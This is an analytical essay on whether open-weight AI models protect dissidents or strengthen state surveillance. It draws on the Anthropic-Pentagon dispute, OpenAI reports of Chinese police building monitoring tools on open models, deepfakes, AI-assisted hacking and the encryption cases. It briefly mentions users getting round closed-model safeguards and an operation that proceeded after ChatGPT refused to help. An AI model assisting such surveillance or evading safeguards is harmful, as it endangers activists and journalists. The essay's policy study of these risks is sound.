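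Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began over this kind of use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

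The courts have since disagreed about the penalties. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model with too many restrictions might fail during a military operation.

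Anthropic has shown that a provider can refuse a state, though it estimates the cost in the billions of dollars. But its refusal probably did little to limit surveillance. Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Its restrictions on Claude's use had also been weak while in force. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see what the department did with Claude.

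Microsoft had more control over a customer in 2025 because the customer's data was on Microsoft's servers. In August, the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. In September, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using. It acted only after journalists had exposed the programme, and the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

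Both cases complicate the argument against concentration. A provider's refusal works only if the state can't get a capable model elsewhere, so it works best when there are few providers. Capable open models make refusal less effective, because an agency can download one without permission. But a government that depends on very few providers has more reason to coerce them, as Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic suggests.

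EFF supported Anthropic in court but does not want people's privacy to depend on such companies. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) objects to letting a few powerful people settle the limits of surveillance in private contract talks, and asks Congress to set them instead. CDT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also sided with Anthropic. Their *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026) addresses how much data the Defense Department and other agencies collect, and the dangers of applying AI to it.

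### Pressure over what a model may say

CDT's warning about "knowledge and expression" also applies to governments if they can tell the handful of companies what to allow. China does this by law, and the results are visible in its companies' models. There are fewer examples elsewhere. In February 2024, an Indian minister said that an answer from Google's Gemini about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist had broken the law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order covers government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to all its customers might change it for all of them.

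In the Anthropic case, EFF agreed with the company that the First Amendment bars the government from making a private company rewrite its code to serve official ends. American companies can raise that defence in court, though one with large federal contracts may prefer not to.

Pressure on a developer can't alter a model that users have already downloaded, but it can shape the model before release. Users are better protected if they can choose among open models from several countries.

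### Suspended accounts and blocked countries

Users of closed models can also lose access. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from using its models. An activist in a country that a provider doesn't serve has to disguise their location and risks losing the account. Governments block services too. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about a month in 2023, and in July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan.

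Governments can also influence who gets a new model. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to. Courts can keep out individual users. A California judge ordered that an alleged stalker's account stay closed, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That order protected a woman who had received death threats, and most people would probably welcome it. Clear cases of a government getting an AI provider to close a dissident's account are hard to find. Providers ban users, but the political cases they publicise mostly involve people working for states.

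Open models help more against blocking than against any other kind of state pressure, because a model saved on a disk works in any country. People still have to get a copy, and China has blocked Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, since 2023. Governments find it much harder to stop people from passing files on memory sticks.

### Do open weights disperse power?

Some civil society groups doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration. In 2023, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* that a few large companies still control the resources needed to build AI and reach users. Developers of open models need enormous computing power and large amounts of data, and most rent the computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Those companies can also benefit when outsiders improve an open model, because they can use the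 improvements and sell the computing power to run the model.

The ACLU and three other organisations took up this criticism in a comment to NTIA. ACLU (2024) quoted the three researchers' view that even the most open systems do not by themselves "ensure democratic access to or meaningful competition in AI". It added that the big cloud companies sell their own closed models and have no duty to host anyone else's. A developer may also adopt openness to attract users and abandon it later, when smaller rivals can no longer catch up. The ACLU still supported openness, mainly because it helps outsiders audit AI systems. NTIA likewise cautioned that a market with many open models may look more diverse than it is.

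This is a strong objection to Mozilla's claims about competition but a weaker one to the claim about surveillance. Even if a few companies trained every model, someone who had downloaded one could still use it privately, because the conversations would stay on their own computer. The developer cannot withdraw that copy or log what the user types into it.

In practice, most conversations do not stay on laptops, and an activist who rents an open model from Amazon or Microsoft is again leaving those conversations with a large company that a government can compel to hand them over. The critics are also right that if the few companies that can afford to train good models stop publishing them, activists will keep their old copies but fall further behind.

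### Would shorter retention and stricter warrants be enough?

Google's handling of location records shows that a provider can end a form of mass search without publishing model weights. Warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene had grown to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. In 2023 the company announced that it would change how it stored location histories, and it now leaves them on users' own devices. Police have been unable to run mass searches of Google's location data since July 2025. Because so many people used Google, its decision protected hundreds of millions of them, including people who would never have changed a setting.

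Chatbot companies could do something similar by keeping chat histories on users' devices and deleting their own copies after the model answers, but they have commercial reasons not to. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six US developers it examined appeared to train on users' chats by default. EFF wants companies to hold less data, fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish the number of demands they receive. It also wants laws that limit what AI companies may collect and keep.

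Such rules would protect far more people from police searches than local models do, because most people will probably keep using hosted chatbots. But a judge can suspend a deletion policy, as Wang did in 2025. A rule about warrants does not stop agencies from buying data or providers from blocking users in a country. And the Fourth Amendment gives little protection to foreigners abroad, whose messages US intelligence agencies can collect from American companies without individual warrants.

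Activists outside the United States are usually in more danger from their own government, which may find it hard to compel an American provider to hand over their data. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) allows disclosure only through legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety. An Egyptian activist might therefore be safer with ChatGPT than with an open model on a server in Cairo. But that activist would be relying on a policy OpenAI can change and on American law, which Egyptians have no vote on.

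## Do open models help repressive governments as much as their critics?

The main objection to the digital rights argument is that open models may strengthen repressive governments more than they protect dissidents. The Egyptian police can download the same models as an Egyptian activist. A model that summarises a reporter's interviews can also summarise intercepted phone calls and pick out the callers who mention a protest. The police can probably do more with these models than the activist can, because they have more recordings and more computing power, and they can arrest people.

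The difference in scale matters because people can read only a fraction of what a state can collect. Suppose an agency intercepts a million messages a day and an analyst can read 2,000. The agency needs 500 analysts to read everything, but only five if a model picks out the most suspicious 1%. A model saves a reporter with 300 documents a few days at most. The agency can also tolerate more mistakes, because a wrongly flagged message mostly harms the person who sent it, while a reporter who publishes a model's error loses credibility.

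Open weights suit such an agency for the same reasons they suit an activist. It can keep its files away from foreign companies, train the model not to refuse, and ignore any provider that disapproves. CDT conceded in 2024 that developers cannot withdraw the weights or consistently monitor the people who use them. NTIA found that American developers cannot tell when or how "countries of concern" use their weights for military and intelligence research.

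### Which models have state-linked users chosen?

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which publishes reports on accounts it has banned. OpenAI competes with the developers of open models and sees only what people type into its own products. Its reports describe four Chinese projects to watch or harass people.

| Project | How people used ChatGPT | Model behind the project |
|---|---|---|
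| Social-media monitor (February 2025) | To debug code and write sales pitches | Probably Llama 3.1 8B, which is open |
| Social-media "probe" (October 2025) | To draft plans and publicity | Unknown |
| Warning system for Uyghur travel (October 2025) | To write a proposal | Unknown |
| Police "cyber special operations" (February 2026) | To edit status reports | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, all open, according to the user |

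The best evidence that someone built a surveillance tool on an open model comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). According to the report, the developers described a product that would scan X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They claimed to have sent its findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. Their code most often specified Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, run through Ollama, a program for using models on one's own computer. That model is small enough to run on a laptop, so restricting the release of only the largest models would not have affected it. OpenAI could not verify the developers' claims or tell whether anyone had deployed the code.

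The two projects in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) were at an earlier stage. One user wanted promotional material for a tool that would search social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people travelled. Neither user used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself, and OpenAI could not determine whether a government entity had used either system.

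The fourth case is much larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports covered a campaign against dissidents at home and abroad. The user wrote that 300 people worked on it in one province, and referred to similar teams in others. The reports mentioned using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing posts, mostly with open models that the teams ran themselves. In one monthly report, the user named DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI matched several of the harassment campaigns to real posts online but could not confirm which models the teams had used.

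State-linked users also turned to ChatGPT itself. The accounts behind the social-media monitor used it to translate announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. OpenAI banned another user who had generated comments attacking Cai Xia, an exiled critic of the Chinese Communist Party. Those comments then appeared on X. Others asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, not the names or funding sources they wanted.

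Together, the reports make it likely that people working for the Chinese state use open models against dissidents. They do not show an open model carrying out censorship, and they contain little evidence about governments without their own AI industry.

### Would these governments manage without open weights?

Defenders of open models can reply that the marginal risk is small, because a repressive state can build its own models or use closed ones. CDT made a version of this reply in 2024, pointing out that many of the largest open models on Hugging Face were already Chinese, and that China could also download models from France and the United Arab Emirates whatever the United States did. The reply is stronger now that Chinese companies publish the best open models, since new American restrictions would take very little away from the Chinese police.

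NTIA set a further condition that also favours openness. When it assessed a possible restriction, it counted only the harm that future models would add to the harm from weights already in circulation. Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, for example, and no later rule can remove it from the computers of people who have it.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the police campaign. Some of its cruellest methods needed little technology. According to the user's reports, officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, and operators posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. Fake obituaries of the activist Jie Lijian spread in August 2023, before DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5 existed. Much of the online work failed. The user recorded that one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them drew over 300 shares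 or comments.

The reply is weaker for a poorer government. China would have Qwen and DeepSeek even if their developers kept the weights private, since it could order the companies to cooperate. A government with no AI companies has such models mainly because someone published them. It could pay for a closed model instead, and NTIA noted that hostile states had used ChatGPT for hacking even though open models were available. But the provider might refuse the work, close the account or publicly disclose what the government was doing.

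A model's refusal may not stop an operation, as one case in the Chinese campaign shows. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI does not know whether another model helped with the plan or people wrote it themselves.

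Exposing a repressive government's use of AI may matter more than refusing to assist it. Nover explains in *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* that OpenAI discovered the Llama-based monitoring tool because its developers used ChatGPT to debug the code. Had they used another open model, the activists it was meant to watch might never have heard of it. Comparisons of capability overlook this drawback of open models. But OpenAI could catch the developers only because it can examine its users' conversations, and that same access makes a closed model risky for dissidents. A provider without that access would protect dissidents, but it would also protect the police.

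Better evidence could show whether open weights substantially help governments repress their critics. Leaked code or purchasing records from a government without its own AI industry would help, especially if they showed that the government built a system on an open model after a closed provider refused to support it. Researchers could also give analysts the same large collection of messages and compare how many government critics they identify using keyword searches, an open model and a closed model. The added risk from open weights would be substantial if the open model did much better than keyword searches and closed providers refused the task, but small if keyword searches did nearly as well.

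### Sexual deepfakes

The evidence of added harm is stronger for fake sexual images. With only some photographs of a woman, an abuser can fine-tune an open image model to produce realistic nude pictures of her. NTIA concluded that open models add risk here beyond that of closed models and older tools, because people can use them to make so many of these images so quickly. It warned that the images can discredit women leaders, journalists and human rights defenders, who include some of the people open models are supposed to protect.

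Closed models can produce these images too. The fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a Microsoft product that used OpenAI's DALL-E. As CDT acknowledged, Microsoft could change its filters afterwards, but nobody can do that for copies of an open model. CDT still thought the added risk from open models was unclear, partly because people could get round the safeguards on closed models, and partly because small specialised models would remain available whatever happened to the large ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people have adapted for this kind of abuse, has only 860 million weights.

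CDT's point about small models is a good reason to doubt that limits on large ones would help, but the harm still results from open release. NTIA gave no example of a government using sexual deepfakes against a journalist. A government would not have to make them itself, though, since its supporters can make them at home and officials can deny involvement.

### Hacking

Activists also have to worry about governments breaking into their accounts. In March 2024, CDT called the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks "under-evidenced", though it said it did not mean to make light of the risk. It cited research by Microsoft and OpenAI that had found attackers using language models as an ordinary productivity tool, without especially new techniques.

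On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked" rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were using AI agents to run software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the spread of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to models over the internet, so attackers may have an alternative to open models.

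The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities. That is limited comfort for activist groups, because a small organisation with no security staff probably has plenty of familiar weaknesses, and cheaper attacks give governments reason to try more targets. However, the NCSC was describing attackers in general, and its warning is not evidence that governments have begun using open models to hack more activists.

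CDT had also argued that defenders would gain the same abilities as attackers. But in September 2026, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The gap may close, but CDT's 2024 assessment is no longer a good reason to assume that open models add little to the danger.

### The encryption precedent

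Digital rights groups have fought before over the publication of software that a government considered dangerous. In the early 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and EFF organised his legal team. Cindy Cohn, who led the team, later became EFF's executive director.

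*Bernstein v. United States* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Bernstein argued that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech, so the government could not make him ask permission before publishing it. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and an appeals panel upheld that result two to one in 1999, stressing that it was not ruling on all software. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

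*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. A different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that the government may regulate code for what it does, if the rule serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the new export rules met that standard.

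It is uncertain whether this protection extends to model weights. CDT warned that restrictions on open models might violate the First Amendment, but in discussing security it called code and models with published weights "quite different artifacts". A programmer can read source code and follow its author's reasoning, whereas nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can learn much by reading billions of numbers in order. But researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, as when they traced censorship inside DeepSeek, so a developer could argue that publishing them communicates scientific information. Even if a court accepted that, the government could still try to justify a restriction by what the model does.

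A larger problem with the practical analogy is that encryption favours the person with something to hide, even against a far richer opponent. A common type of key is 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer testing a trillion a second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. Extra computers are therefore almost useless to the police unless they find a flaw in the cipher or get hold of the phone. But extra computers and data do help police who use language models to watch people.

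Governments use encryption too, but when the police encrypt their own messages, they do not expose anyone else's, whereas using a model to sort intercepted messages does. The reporter with a secret source is protected by working on a disconnected laptop. The open model makes that possible, but it cannot hide the reporter from a government running another copy.

The encryption cases do support a narrower argument against American controls on publishing model weights. Export controls on encryption mostly restrained people who obeyed American law, while foreigners could write or obtain strong encryption elsewhere. Controls on open models would have the same problem now that so many of the models come from China. This is a good argument against the controls, but it isn't evidence that open models shift power towards dissidents.

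### Restricting uses instead of models

Even if governments cannot effectively control the models, they could still ban the worst uses. Access Now has campaigned for similar limits on other surveillance technologies. In 2021, it joined Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other groups in calling for a ban on uses of facial recognition that enable mass surveillance. It has also called for a halt to the sale and use of spyware until governments adopt human rights safeguards. A ban on using AI to search private messages for political opinions would follow the same approach. It would apply equally to open and closed models, and reporters could still run models on their own laptops.

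Such a ban works best where independent courts can enforce it against the police, and much less well when the government is the abuser. No Chinese court is likely to stop the police from tracking Uyghur travellers. Even the European Union's AI Act, which restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, has exceptions for serious crimes and does not cover national security. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway.

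Other countries can sometimes restrain an abusive government through its suppliers. In 2021, the United States restricted exports to NSO Group, the Israeli company that sells Pegasus spyware to governments, and in 2025 an American judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users. Open models weaken this pressure. When someone chose Llama for a surveillance tool, Meta could not cut them off by closing an account. NTIA noted that licence terms against harmful uses can be hard to enforce.

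A surveillance system still needs more than a model, and outsiders may be able to block access to the other parts. The Chinese social-media monitor depended on posts from American platforms, which can try to block automated collection. Platforms can also remove the fake accounts that governments use for harassment. By the police user's count, platforms took down almost 200 accounts in the first few days of the operation against Takaichi. These measures can help exiles who speak out on X or Facebook, but they cannot stop a government from analysing calls it intercepts on its own telephone network.
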